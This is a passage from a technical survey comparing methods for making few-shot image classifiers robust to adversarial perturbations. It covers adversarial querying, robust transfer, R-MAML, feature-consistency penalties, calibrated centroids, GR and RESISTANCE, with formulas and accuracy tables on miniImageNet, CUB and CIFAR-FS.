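The earlier two-dimensional ProtoNet example shows why the gradient should pass through the fitting. The prototypes were at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the query from class A was at (0.8, 0), 0.2 from the boundary. Suppose the attacker can shift the query's features by 0.25. Training can make the backbone less sensitive, so that the shift falls below 0.2, or change where the backbone puts the support images. If prototype B moves to (2.2, 0), the boundary moves to 1.1 and the query is 0.3 away from it, so a shift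 of 0.25 no longer crosses it. A loss that treated the prototypes as fixed would give no gradient for moving them. Ordinary adversarial training has no prototypes, although training for 64 classes may separate the features of new classes as a side effect.

Adversarial querying adds training time mainly because of the attacks, and the increase varies a lot between learners. On four graphics cards, it raised the time per epoch from 0.047 to 0.065 hours for ProtoNet and from 0.33 to 1.54 hours for MetaOptNet. Over the 60 epochs that Goldblum and colleagues used, MetaOptNet's training time therefore rose from under a day to almost four days.

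### The comparison with robust transfer

The natural alternative is *robust transfer*, where a backbone is trained with ordinary adversarial training on all the base classes at once and then reused. Goldblum and colleagues trained each learner's backbone this way, with seven-step PGD, and then added the learner's usual head. Each pair in the table has the same backbone architecture and kind of head, and the attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255.

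| Learner, 5-shot miniImageNet | Clean accuracy, transfer | Clean accuracy, adversarial querying | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, adversarial querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 32.79% | 33.45% | 18.03% | 23.07% |
| ProtoNet | 31.14% | 52.04% | 22.31% | 27.99% |
| R2-D2 | 39.13% | 57.87% | 25.33% | 31.52% |
| MetaOptNet | 50.23% | 60.71% | 22.45% | 28.08% |

Adversarial querying beats robust transfer in every comparison here. For R2-D2, its robust accuracy is about six points higher and its clean accuracy almost 19 points higher. Defences usually lose clean accuracy when they gain robust accuracy, so a lead on both is a strong result. The lead in robust accuracy for R2-D2 grew under a harder attack, in which PGD restarted from 20 random points for each image. Robust accuracy was then 30.31% with adversarial querying and 19.75% with robust transfer.

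Counting 1-shot tasks and CIFAR-FS, Goldblum and colleagues compared adversarial querying with robust transfer 14 times, and adversarial querying had the higher robust accuracy in 13. The exception is ProtoNet on 1-shot miniImageNet, with 17.69% against 18.06% for robust transfer. This is weak evidence against adversarial querying, because a classifier that gave every image the same label would score 20% under any attack. Seven of the eight robust accuracies on 1-shot miniImageNet are below 20%, so most of adversarial querying's wins there are weak evidence too. The near-tie for ProtoNet on 1-shot CIFAR-FS, 26.48% against 26.25%, is more informative because both networks had learned something. Training on episodes improved clean accuracy there by seven points but barely changed robust accuracy.

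The baseline is open to doubt. R2-D2 without a defence scores 73.02% on clean images, and the transferred version scores 39.13%. Some of that drop comes from adversarial training, and some may come from putting a ridge regression head on a backbone that was never trained with one. Goldblum and colleagues don't report results for an undefended network transferred in the same way, which would have separated the two causes. They also did not search for good training settings, and later work disputes how well robust transfer performs when the features are reused carefully.

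Robustness also depends on the classification head. On the same backbone, undefended R2-D2, which uses ridge regression, and MetaOptNet, which uses an SVM, are almost equally accurate on clean images (73.02% and 73.15% on 5-shot miniImageNet). After adversarial querying, R2-D2 had 31.52% robust accuracy and MetaOptNet had 24.68%, so ridge regression may suit the defence better. This is a little surprising because an SVM is designed to leave a margin, but that margin is between support features, and the attacker moves the query's features.

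### Why training attacks only the queries

Adversarial training usually attacks every training image, which in an episode would include the support images. Goldblum and colleagues attack only the query images, because the network's owner wants to minimise the loss on attacked queries after the network is fitted to clean support images. Attacking only the support images would instead train the network to do well on clean queries after a robust adaptation.

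Attacking both the support and query images doubles the number of attacks. Goldblum and colleagues tried it with MAML. On 5-shot miniImageNet, attacking the queries alone gave 23.07% robust and 33.45% clean accuracy, and attacking both gave 22.55% and 29.98%. On 1-shot miniImageNet the result reverses, with 17.90% robust accuracy for queries alone and 19.07% for both. Both robust accuracies are again below 20%, and the clean accuracies are only 21.42% and 22.39%. Neither network had learned much, so the reversal isn't evidence that either method is better.

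A more practical problem is that a network that has always adapted to attacked support images does badly when it receives clean ones. In 5-shot tasks on Omniglot's handwritten characters, the MAML model trained on attacked queries alone kept 95.85% accuracy under attack. The model trained on attacked queries and attacked support images kept only 77.73% when it adapted to clean support images at deployment, and 95.65% when it adapted to attacked ones. With the second model, the wildlife inspector would have to attack the 25 reference photographs for every new task to get the robustness that the simpler method already provides.

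Goldblum and colleagues' main table compares adversarial querying on R2-D2 with ADML, which uses MAML and attacks the support images on one of its two paths. Adversarial querying scores higher there on both robustness and clean accuracy. When both methods use MAML, adversarial querying is 4.6 points more robust than ADML but 14.3 points less accurate on clean images. Much of its advantage in the main table therefore comes from being able to use a better learner.

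### Updating only the last layer

Adapting all of MAML's layers to clean support images could damage the robustness they gained in training. Goldblum and colleagues cite earlier work on transfer learning that found robustness mainly in the early layers and showed that retraining those layers loses much of it. They tested this by training a MAML model on attacked queries while adapting only the final layer in each episode. On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 23.07% to 25.15% and clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06%.

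Freezing the backbone should help somewhat, because adaptation then can't change how sensitive its features are to changes in a given image. If all the layers are updated, that sensitivity depends partly on 25 clean images, and the adaptation loss does not penalize an increase. ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet already freeze their backbones, which may be part of why they do better than MAML.

The gain isn't universal. *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* ran a similar comparison on 1-shot miniImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Adapting only the last layer cut training time by a third, but it lowered clean accuracy from 40.9% to 37.46% and barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 22.9% to 22.7%. With such a small budget, adapting the earlier layers may do too little damage for freezing them to help.

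### At which stage MAML needs robustness

ADML attacks images during adaptation as well as afterwards, and adversarial querying attacks them only afterwards. The R-MAML work in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* puts both choices into one formula. Write $L$ for the ordinary loss and $R$ for the loss on attacked images. For tasks $i$ with support sets $S_i$ and queries $Q_i$, training solves

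$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \left[L_{Q_i}(\theta'_i) + \gamma_{out} R_{Q_i}(\theta'_i)\right], \qquad \theta'_i = \arg\min_{\theta_i}\left[L_{S_i}(\theta_i) + \gamma_{in} R_{S_i}(\theta_i)\right]$$

where the minimisation on the right starts from θ and in practice takes only a few gradient steps. The weight $\gamma_{in}$ controls robustness during adaptation, and $\gamma_{out}$ controls it in the update that follows. Models with both weights above zero and models with $\gamma_{in} = 0$ had nearly the same accuracy under PGD at every test budget up to 10/255. Adding attacks at deployment did little for a model trained with $\gamma_{in} = 0$, raising robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowering clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. This supports Goldblum and colleagues' decision to leave the support images alone, and it comes from a separate implementation.

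Adversarial querying corresponds to $\gamma_{in} = 0$ and an infinite $\gamma_{out}$, because it has no loss on clean queries. R-MAML keeps that loss and sets $\gamma_{out}$ to 0.2. In the 1-shot tests, adversarial querying reached 29.6% clean and 24.9% robust accuracy, while R-MAML's clean accuracy was eleven points higher and its robust accuracy two points lower.

Two additions improved on this. Generating the training attacks with FGSM from a random starting point cut the time per epoch from 54 to 44 minutes without reducing robust accuracy. Adding a *contrastive* loss, which pulls together the features of an image, a transformed copy and an attacked copy, gave 38.60% clean and 26.81% robust accuracy, both higher than with adversarial querying.

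The paper also tested a baseline without episodes, in which ordinary adversarial training on the whole dataset reached only 28.22% clean and 19.02% robust accuracy. This is weak evidence for episodes, because the baseline was a poor few-shot learner even without adversarial training. The same kind of training with no defence reached only 29.74% on clean images, compared with 43.6% for MAML.

### More support images in training than in testing

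Much of R-MAML's higher clean accuracy comes from how it weights the two losses. *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* gave clean and attacked queries equal weight in R-MAML and compared it with the earlier methods on the same networks. It then tried training with more support images per class than the test will provide, which needs no new loss. The table shows results on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet under ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 2.

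| Method | Clean / robust accuracy, four-layer network | Clean / robust accuracy, ResNet-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended MAML | 45.00% / 0.60% | 53.27% / 3.00% |
| ADML | 37.77% / 27.15% | 51.32% / 31.30% |
| Adversarial querying | 34.69% / 28.08% | 49.36% / 32.40% |
| R-MAML, equal weights | 37.16% / 27.87% | 50.71% / 31.14% |
| The same, 2 training shots | 41.68% / 28.12% | 52.78% / 32.57% |
| The same, 6 training shots | 43.82% / 26.71% | 53.00% / 30.88% |

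The three earlier methods are within about a percentage point of each other in robust accuracy on either network. If training uses attacked queries, also attacking some of the support images seems to make little difference.

The number of training shots matters more. Going from one to two raised the four-layer network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points without lowering robustness. Going to six raised clean accuracy by another two points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points. For undefended MAML, by contrast, extra training shots reduced clean accuracy in 1-shot tests.

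The proposed explanation is that attacked queries narrow the range of features the network uses. The paper measures this by the feature space's *intrinsic dimension*, here the number of principal components needed to keep 90% of the variance in the features. With one training shot, it is 80 for undefended MAML and 22 for robust MAML, which needs six shots to reach 86. Over the same range, the number of components needed to describe the attacker's changes rises only from 4 to 9, which fits the small loss in robust accuracy. Undefended MAML goes from 80 to 103 with a second shot and gets worse, so a higher dimension isn't always better. The paper argues that about 80 suits 1-shot tasks and anything above that overfits. This is consistent with the numbers, but nobody varied the dimension directly to check.

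Network size may be just as important. Adversarial querying lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points in the four-layer network but by only 3.9 in the larger ResNet-12. The benefit of a second training shot is also half as large with ResNet-12. The extra support images may partly make up for a lack of capacity, which Mądry and colleagues had already found to be a problem for adversarial training.

### From similar images to similar tasks

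Li and colleagues developed a more general argument for episodes. The usual assumption is that training and test images come from the same distribution, which they call *sample-level* consistency. New classes break this assumption, so Li and colleagues replace it with *task-level* consistency. Telling five classes apart from a few clean examples, with some of the queries under attack, is the same kind of problem whether the images show dogs or parrots. If training and test tasks come from similar distributions, a defence that works on the training tasks should also work on the test tasks.

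Their basic objective sums over episodes $i$ and their queries $x$:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \sum_{x \in Q_i} \left[ L(x, S_i, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, S_i, y)\right]$$

This method is close to adversarial querying with the clean loss kept at equal weight. Training ran for 200,000 episodes and used FGSM with a perturbation budget drawn at random for each episode, up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

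Task-level consistency is an assumption that may not hold. The 64 base classes of miniImageNet can form 7.6 million different sets of five, but every training task still draws on the same 64 classes. The assumption is most reasonable when the base and novel classes are drawn at random from the same larger collection, as in miniImageNet's random split. It is less clear for a model that trains on everyday objects and then has to distinguish five species of parrot.

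### Penalties for features and predictions that move

Li and colleagues add a penalty to this objective for the difference between a clean query and its attacked version. They propose three such penalties, two of which compare features and rely on the local descriptors that DN4 uses. The penalty's weight is chosen on the validation classes.

An ordinary network pools an image's features into one vector, and one vector gives no idea of how the features vary. DN4's 441 descriptors per image are enough to estimate a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the clean image, and likewise $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ for the attacked one. Li and colleagues treat the descriptors as normally distributed and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. This is the KLD penalty:

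$$\mathrm{KLD} = \tfrac12\left[\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_a^{-1}\Sigma) + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_a}{\det \Sigma} + (\mu_a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_a^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu) - c\right]$$

where $c$ is the length of a descriptor. It is zero when the means and covariances agree. Individual descriptors may still change. If an attack merely shuffled them around the grid, the penalty would stay at zero, and so it should, because DN4 ignores where in the image a descriptor comes from. The looseness is deliberate, and the aim is again to avoid overfitting to the base classes.

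The task-conditioned measure, TCD, also takes account of the support set. Let $\Sigma_S$ be the covariance of all the support images' descriptors. Then

$$\mathrm{TCD} = (\mu-\mu_a)^{\top}\Sigma_S^{-1}(\mu-\mu_a) + \left\|\Sigma_S^{-1/2}(\Sigma - \Sigma_a)\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\right\|_F^2$$

where the second term adds up the squared entries of the matrix. Dividing by $\Sigma_S$ means that a shift counts for more in directions where the support images vary little. For example, suppose an attack moves the mean of one feature by 0.1, and that this feature is uncorrelated with the others. If its standard deviation across the support set is also 0.1, the shift adds 1 to the first term. If the standard deviation is 1, it adds only 0.01. The weakness is that $\Sigma_S$ is harder to estimate from fewer support images, and Li and colleagues blame this for TCD's less competitive results in 1-shot tasks.

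The last penalty, SKL, compares predictions. With $p$ and $q$ for the predicted class probabilities on the clean and the attacked image,

$$\mathrm{SKL} = \tfrac12\left[\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right]$$

Calling SKL a "looser" alternative to the squared difference used in adversarial logit pairing is questionable. Li and colleagues' formula for the squared difference also compares probabilities, so by Pinsker's inequality the squared difference can never exceed twice the SKL. A network with a small SKL must therefore have a small squared difference too, but the reverse need not hold. If SKL generalises better, the reason is probably something other than looseness, such as easier optimisation. Li and colleagues also argue that SKL is more stable to optimise than the usual one-directional divergence.

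In Li and colleagues' 5-shot tests with FGSM at 0.01, adding SKL to episodic adversarial training raised DN4's robust accuracy by 3 to 11 points on all six datasets. KLD and TCD raised it on five of the six and lowered it slightly on the sixth, a dataset of car models. On miniImageNet, robust accuracy was 54.97% with no penalty, 59.24% with KLD, 60.65% with TCD and 62.68% with SKL.

The ranking of the penalties is less certain. Li and colleagues trained three of their models six times each, changing only the random seed, and the results varied so much that they would not call one model strictly better than another. They then fixed a single seed for every method. That makes the results reproducible, but each method is still judged on one run, which may be a lucky one.

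Li and colleagues also trained with ten-step PGD instead of FGSM, at a budget of 0.02. DN4's accuracy under PGD rose from 28.60% to 50.31%, while its clean accuracy fell from 71.86% to 66.96%. Adding TCD raised accuracy under PGD to 58.83% and clean accuracy to 68.43%, so the penalties also help against multi-step attacks.

### DN4 with and without episodes

Li and colleagues' main evidence for episodic training is the full version of their DN4 experiment, which switches adversarial training and episodic training on and off separately. It tests the four resulting DN4 models on 5-shot miniImageNet with FGSM at 0.01, a much weaker attack than PGD at 8/255.

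| Training of DN4 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.74% | 21.54% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 52.12% | 38.19% |
| Episodic | 70.39% | 8.65% |
| Episodic adversarial | 71.54% | 54.97% |

Episodic adversarial training is 16.8 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under attack and 19.4 points more accurate on clean images. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of episodic training without a defence, so adding robustness does not seem to reduce it. Goldblum and colleagues' R2-D2 lost 15 points of clean accuracy, but it was trained against larger perturbations and without a loss term for clean images.

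However, episodes make DN4 a better few-shot learner even without a defence or an attack, raising its clean accuracy from 57.74% to 70.39%. A classifier that gets more clean images right has more correct answers to keep under attack. DN4's robust accuracy is 73% of its clean accuracy after ordinary adversarial training and 77% after episodic adversarial training. If the episodic version had kept only 73%, its robust accuracy would still have been about 52%. By this rough measure, about 14 points of the 16.8-point gain in robust accuracy come with the higher clean accuracy.

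The same calculation is less favourable to Goldblum and colleagues' result. Their transferred R2-D2 keeps 65% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the one trained by adversarial querying keeps 54%. The ratio is a crude guide, because a classifier that always gives the same answer keeps 100%, but it suggests that the transferred network's main problem was recognising the new classes even without an attack.

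Supporters of episodes can fairly reply that the classifier's owner cares about how many attacked images it gets right, whatever the reason. Better few-shot learning also doesn't produce robustness by itself, since episodes without a defence lowered DN4's robust accuracy from 21.54% to 8.65%. Episodes raised it only when combined with adversarial training.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on using DN4. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with ProtoNet and with DeepEMD, a learner that matches local features between images. Training on episodes raised ProtoNet's clean accuracy from 54.61% to 63.70% but its robust accuracy only from 36.58% to 39.05%. DeepEMD's robust accuracy rose from 37.61% to 38.35%. ProtoNet's gain in robust accuracy shrank from 6.9 points at an attack budget of 0.003 to 2.5 points at 0.01, while DN4's stayed between 17 and 19 points. Goldblum and colleagues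 found a gain of 5.7 points for ProtoNet at a larger budget of 8/255, so the benefit needn't vanish as budgets grow, but they trained on stronger attacks.

A fairer test would start from a non-episodic learner that is just as accurate on clean images, which should be possible. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) cites work showing that standard supervised training can match or outperform episodic training in some settings, particularly as the number of training classes grows.

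## The view that ordinary adversarial training is enough

In 2022, two groups built non-episodic learners that were about as accurate on clean images as the episodic ones, and both concluded that robustness doesn't require episodic training. Both started from robust transfer, the reuse of an adversarially trained backbone on new classes, which Goldblum and colleagues had found inadequate. Subramanya and Pirsiavash used standard adversarial training and improved the way they reused the features. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) added losses to the adversarial training in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*.

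In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, a shorter account of their work, Subramanya and Pirsiavash suggest that episodes may teach a backbone less because the class labels keep changing. Spaniels may be class 1 in one episode and class 4 in the next, so the network gets no stable idea of a spaniel and only learns to adapt quickly. A 64-class classifier, by contrast, has to separate spaniels from the same 63 other classes throughout training. This argument is stronger against MAML, whose output layer uses the numbered labels, than against ProtoNet, which gives the same answer however the classes are numbered.

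### Averaged weights and calibrated centroids

Subramanya and Pirsiavash's first change is *weight averaging*. During adversarial training they keep a second copy θ′ of the backbone's weights and nudge it towards the current weights θ after every update:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

Training continues with θ, and only the few-shot tasks use θ′, which is roughly the average of θ over the last 1,000 updates. That is less than two passes through miniImageNet's base images. Individual updates are noisy, and averaging tends to give weights in a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less.

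The second change is the head. With one photograph per species, the centre of a class is wherever that photograph happens to fall, and a parrot caught in flight may look quite unlike the others. Base classes have hundreds of images each, so their centres are reliable, and some of them may resemble the new class. The *calibrated nearest centroid* averages the features $z_j$ of a support image with the centres $\mu^b_i$ of the $m$ nearest base classes, which form the set $S_j$:

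$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{m+1}\left(z_j + \sum_{i \in S_j} \mu^b_i\right)$$

In a 5-shot task, the method does this for each support image and averages the five results. It then assigns each query to the class whose centre is closest to it in direction. Before these steps, it takes the square root of every feature, which brings the features closer to a normal distribution.

For example, suppose the only photograph of parrot A has the features (6, 0), and the two nearest base centres are (3, 3) and (3, 6). The calibrated centre is (4, 3). Parrot B's centre lies on the second axis. Only directions count, so each position can be described by its angle from the first axis. Without calibration, A's centre is at 0° and B's is at 90°, so the boundary is at 45°. Another photograph of parrot A, with the features (5, 4), is at about 39°, which is 6° from the boundary. Calibration moves A's centre to 37° and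 the boundary to 63°, so an attacker has to turn this photograph's features by about 25° instead of 6°.

However, the classifier now mistakes any photograph of parrot B between 45° and 63° for parrot A. Calibration therefore helps only if the nearby base centres lie in the direction of A's other photographs. Subramanya and Pirsiavash got the best results with two base centres and used two everywhere. They seem to have compared the options on test tasks, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

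### Results on miniImageNet

The table shows 5-shot clean accuracy, followed by robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained all the networks themselves, including those for adversarial querying.

| Backbone | Adversarial querying | Linear head | Calibrated centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.32% / 32.18% | 61.35% / 30.63% | 61.30% / 33.41% |
| ResNet12 | 69.69% / 35.55% | 65.83% / 35.29% | 66.48% / 38.83% |
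| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% / 33.62% | 72.11% / 32.29% | 70.13% / 35.40% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11% / 33.62% | 62.93% / 30.52% | 63.60% / 36.06% |
| DenseNet121 | 56.65% / 17.77% | 57.45% / 27.89% | 58.59% / 32.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.97% / 16.69% | 59.84% / 27.11% | 60.92% / 33.87% |

The linear head matters most for the dispute because it is close to the robust transfer that Goldblum and colleagues tested. With R2-D2, they found robust transfer about six points behind adversarial querying under attack and almost 19 behind on clean images. Here, with ResNet18, the linear head is 1.5 points less robust and two points more accurate on clean images. The backbones and heads differ between the two papers, but most of the earlier gap evidently came from how Goldblum and colleagues did the transfer, and closing it did not require episodes.

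Still, the linear head scores lower than adversarial querying on all four ResNets, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash accept that the linear head isn't sufficient alone. The calibrated centroid scores higher than adversarial querying on all six backbones, by 1.2 points with ResNet18. The 95% confidence intervals, about half a point either way, don't overlap, but they cover only the random choice of test tasks, not the variation between training runs, which Li and colleagues had found to be large.

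The DenseNet results are less dramatic than they look. Adversarial querying's robust accuracy is below the 20% expected from guessing, although its clean accuracy is almost as high as the linear head's. The network learned to classify new classes but gained little robustness, so training seems to have gone wrong. Subramanya and Pirsiavash report difficulty scaling episodic training with PGD to large networks. That is a practical reason to prefer the simpler method, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned episodic DenseNet would fail.

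In R-MAML's own setting, 1-shot miniImageNet with a budget of 2/255, the calibrated centroid reached 30.77% robust accuracy with a four-layer network and 35.59% with ResNet18. R-MAML's best variant fell from 26.81% with the four-layer network to 21.47% with ResNet18. However, in the later work on the number of training shots, R-MAML was more robust with ResNet-12 than with the four-layer network, so larger networks don't always reduce its robustness.

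A defence can also score well against PGD just because it makes the gradients useless to the attacker. Subramanya and Pirsiavash looked for signs of this with ResNet12. Robust accuracy barely changed when they raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 200 (from 38.83% to 38.62%), and it fell to zero as they raised the perturbation budget towards 128/255. We would expect both results if the robustness were real.

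### How much comes from the averaging and how much from the head

Subramanya and Pirsiavash switched the two changes on and off separately, using ResNet18 on 5-shot miniImageNet. They also tried a third head, *distribution calibration*, which other researchers had developed to improve clean accuracy.

| Head | Clean / robust, no averaging | Clean / robust, with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 59.30% / 27.96% | 61.35% / 30.63% |
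| Calibrated centroid | 58.22% / 30.42% | 61.30% / 33.41% |
| Distribution calibration | 58.04% / 13.97% | 59.78% / 19.49% |

Averaging adds 2.7 points of robust accuracy with the linear head and 3.0 with the calibrated centroid. Replacing the linear head with the calibrated centroid adds 2.5 points without averaging and 2.8 with it. The two changes help about equally, and the method needs both to beat adversarial querying, which reaches 32.18%.

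Averaging does not help adversarial querying in the same way. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash combined the two, robust accuracy fell from 32.18% to 31.37%. They did not report results for a calibrated head on a backbone trained by adversarial querying. The calibrated head does not require ordinary training, because one can compute base-class centres with any backbone. If the head also added 2.8 points to adversarial querying, adversarial querying would be ahead again.

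Distribution calibration performs very badly. Like the calibrated centroid, it uses the feature means of similar base classes, but it also uses their covariances. It then draws many artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution with the resulting mean and covariance, and fits a logistic regression to them. These vectors are all clean, and the usual attacks can't be applied to them during training because they have no pixels. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the classifier becomes biased towards them and puts its boundaries in fragile places.

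Training on clean features only can't be the whole explanation, since the linear head does the same and keeps 27.96%. The large number of artificial vectors probably matters too. With a thousand samples instead of five, a classifier can detect that some feature hardly varies within each class and rely on it heavily. Such a feature is excellent evidence on clean images, but relying on it lets an attacker change the answer with a small shift in that feature.

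Freezing the backbone also mattered. Robust accuracy fell from 30.6% to 28.33% when Subramanya and Pirsiavash let the support images update the last block of ResNet18 along with the linear head, and to 25.72% when they updated the last two blocks. A linear head on a frozen robust backbone has since become a standard baseline outside few-shot learning too. *BIRD* (2025) notes that the robustness of such a model depends largely on the features from pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that pretrained models' vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with their vulnerability on other datasets with a new linear head. Neither result concerns five-image tasks, but both fit the view that robustness comes mostly from the backbone.

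### Birds, and a larger set of base classes

CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is the closest published equivalent of the parrot task. Subramanya and Pirsiavash used 100 species as base classes and 50 others as novel classes. On 5-shot tasks with ResNet18, robust accuracy was 37.10% for adversarial querying, 37.06% for the linear head and 44.33% for the calibrated centroid, which also had the highest clean accuracy (71.51%). The calibrated centroid's lead of about seven points makes sense, since the base classes nearest to a new bird are other birds.

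On tieredImageNet the lead nearly disappears. The calibrated centroid reached 44.64% and adversarial querying 43.73%, with overlapping confidence intervals, while the linear head reached 40.30%. The dataset's 351 base classes and 160 novel classes come from different broad categories, so the two sets are less alike.

However, similarity between classes doesn't fully explain the gains from calibration. Calibration improved on the linear head by 7.3 points on CUB and 4.3 on tieredImageNet, but by only 2.8 on miniImageNet, where novel classes can closely resemble base classes. Perhaps having 351 centres to choose from on tieredImageNet makes up for the greater distance between its categories.

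### Dong and colleagues' extra losses

Dong, Wang and colleagues' method, called GR in later comparisons, adds three components to the same adversarial training on all base classes. At deployment it replaces the 64-class output layer with ProtoNet's head.

The first component is a small auxiliary classifier that predicts from an image's features whether the image is clean or attacked. Training optimizes the backbone to make this prediction easy. Dong and colleagues argue that the additional supervision helps a backbone with limited data, and that features should change consistently under attack, even though one would expect robust features to stay the same.

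The second component is the *feature purifier*, a small network $p$ that takes the features from the backbone $f$ and tries to undo the attack. Its loss is

$$L_{fp} = \|p(f(x)) - f(x)\|^2 + \|p(f(x+\delta)) - f(x)\|^2$$

averaged over images and features. The first term keeps clean features as they are, and the second moves attacked features back to their clean values. This makes the auxiliary classifier look more sensible, since a purifier can remove an attack more easily if the features show that there was one. The attacker in their tests computes gradients through the purifier as well, which is essential for a fair white-box test.

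The third component gives more weight to images that are easy to attack. If $t$ is the number of PGD steps that first changes the prediction, out of at most $T = 7$, and $v$ is the change in the loss, the weight of an image is

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+\tanh(4 - 10t/T)}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{v_{max}}$$

where $v_{max}$ is the largest change in the batch. An image that the first step flips, with the largest change in loss, gets a weight of almost 1. One that flips only at the seventh step, with a quarter of the largest change, gets about 0.13. The number of steps alone would be a coarse measure, and the second term separates images that flip at the same step.

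On 5-shot miniImageNet with ResNet-12, GR scored 64.60% on clean images and 50.71% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. In the same tests, adversarial querying scored 64.47% and 30.80%, and R-MAML 62.75% and 45.78%. The ablation shows where the 50.71% comes from:

| Training, 5-shot miniImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60.65% | 47.41% |
| One added component | 61.77–62.02% | 48.32–48.78% |
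| Two added components | 62.42–63.94% | 49.22–50.09% |
| All three | 64.60% | 50.71% |

The three components together add 3.3 points of robust accuracy and four points of clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training without any of them is already more robust than both episodic methods. That result is the better evidence for the view that episodes are unnecessary, because it does not depend on the new components. But Subramanya and Pirsiavash got 35.29% from almost the same recipe with a linear head, so absolute figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

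### Do episodes overfit the base classes?

Dong and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting. They suggest that training on a huge number of episodes from the same 64 classes fits the network too closely to those classes, so its defence fails on new ones. They cite tests with larger perturbation budgets and on other datasets. When they raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 in 5-shot tasks, the robust accuracy of adversarial querying fell from 48.51% to 8.13%, while GR's fell from 57.12% to 42.43%.

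R-MAML's results count against this explanation. It also trains on episodes, yet its robust accuracy fell only from 54.53% to 38.25%. It kept 70% of its robust accuracy, close to GR's 74%, while adversarial querying kept 17%. Episodes alone therefore can't have caused adversarial querying's drop in these tests. A larger budget is also an odd test of overfitting to classes, because the classes are the same at every budget. The drop in robust accuracy from base to novel classes has not yet been measured, and it should be larger for episodic training if training on episodes causes overfitting.

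Later results from the same lead author weaken the explanation further. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) compares the earlier methods with a new one, RESISTANCE, on ResNet-12. It uses AutoAttack, which runs several attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. The table gives 5-shot results at 8/255, with clean accuracy first.

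| Method | Training | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | Episodes | 64.47% / 25.72% | 65.78% / 41.56% |
| R-MAML | Episodes | 62.75% / 36.12% | 65.61% / 27.77% |
| Li and colleagues | Episodes | 64.95% / 46.50% | 65.84% / 50.64% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | All base classes | 61.65% / 45.23% | 64.44% / 43.19% |
| GR | All base classes | 64.60% / 47.59% | 66.99% / 50.91% |
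| RESISTANCE | Both | 68.79% / 50.52% | 74.83% / 58.76% |

Li and colleagues' episodic method is within about a percentage point of GR on both datasets. If episodic training caused harmful overfitting, it should show most on FC100, where the novel classes are less like the base classes, but the two methods are practically equal there (30.97% and 30.98%). The three episodic methods differ from one another far more than the best episodic method differs from the best ordinary one.

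### RESISTANCE

RESISTANCE combines the two kinds of training on the premise that they produce different sorts of robustness. According to Dong and colleagues, an episodic learner tends to scatter a class over several clusters, which a weak attack can push into a neighbouring class. They argue that a learner trained on all classes forms more compact clusters that resist stronger attacks. The comparison of the earlier methods modestly supports this. On 5-shot miniImageNet, Li and colleagues' episodic method beats GR by 0.8 points at an attack budget of 4/255 but loses to it by 2.2 points at 12/255.

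The method trains two copies of the same backbone on the same episodes. The episodic branch has a ProtoNet head and classifies the queries among the episode's five classes. The other branch has a fixed output for every base class and classifies the same queries among all of them. Each branch minimises its loss on clean queries plus a penalty for how far an attack can change its predictions. With $\theta_s$ for the weights of the episodic branch and $\theta_c$ for those of the other, a third set of weights $\theta_u$ follows their average:

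$$\theta_u \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_u + 0.01\left(\tfrac12\theta_s + \tfrac12\theta_c\right)$$

Training lasts 50 epochs of 512 episodes each. From epoch 40, RESISTANCE copies $\theta_u$ back into both branches after every ten updates. Otherwise the two networks could drift so far apart that averaging their weights would be meaningless. For deployment, Dong and colleagues keep only $\theta_u$ and fit a logistic regression to the clean support features.

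With PGD's usual random starting points, the two branches may end up training on quite different attacks on the same image. To make the attacks more consistent, RESISTANCE also shares one starting perturbation per base class between the branches. During training, it adjusts each perturbation to push the images of that class away from their average features in all three networks at once. PGD then continues from that perturbation separately for each branch.

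The other device slows down whichever branch is more robust. Let κ be the ratio between the attack's effect on the less robust branch's predictions and its effect on the more robust branch's predictions. The more robust branch then trains at the learning rate

$$\eta' = \eta\left[1 - \tanh(\tau \ln \kappa)\right]$$

With the paper's setting of τ = 0.5, this simplifies to $2\eta/(\kappa+1)$. If the attack affects one branch twice as much as the other, the more robust branch trains at two thirds of its normal rate. If it affects one branch three times as much, the more robust branch trains at half its normal rate.

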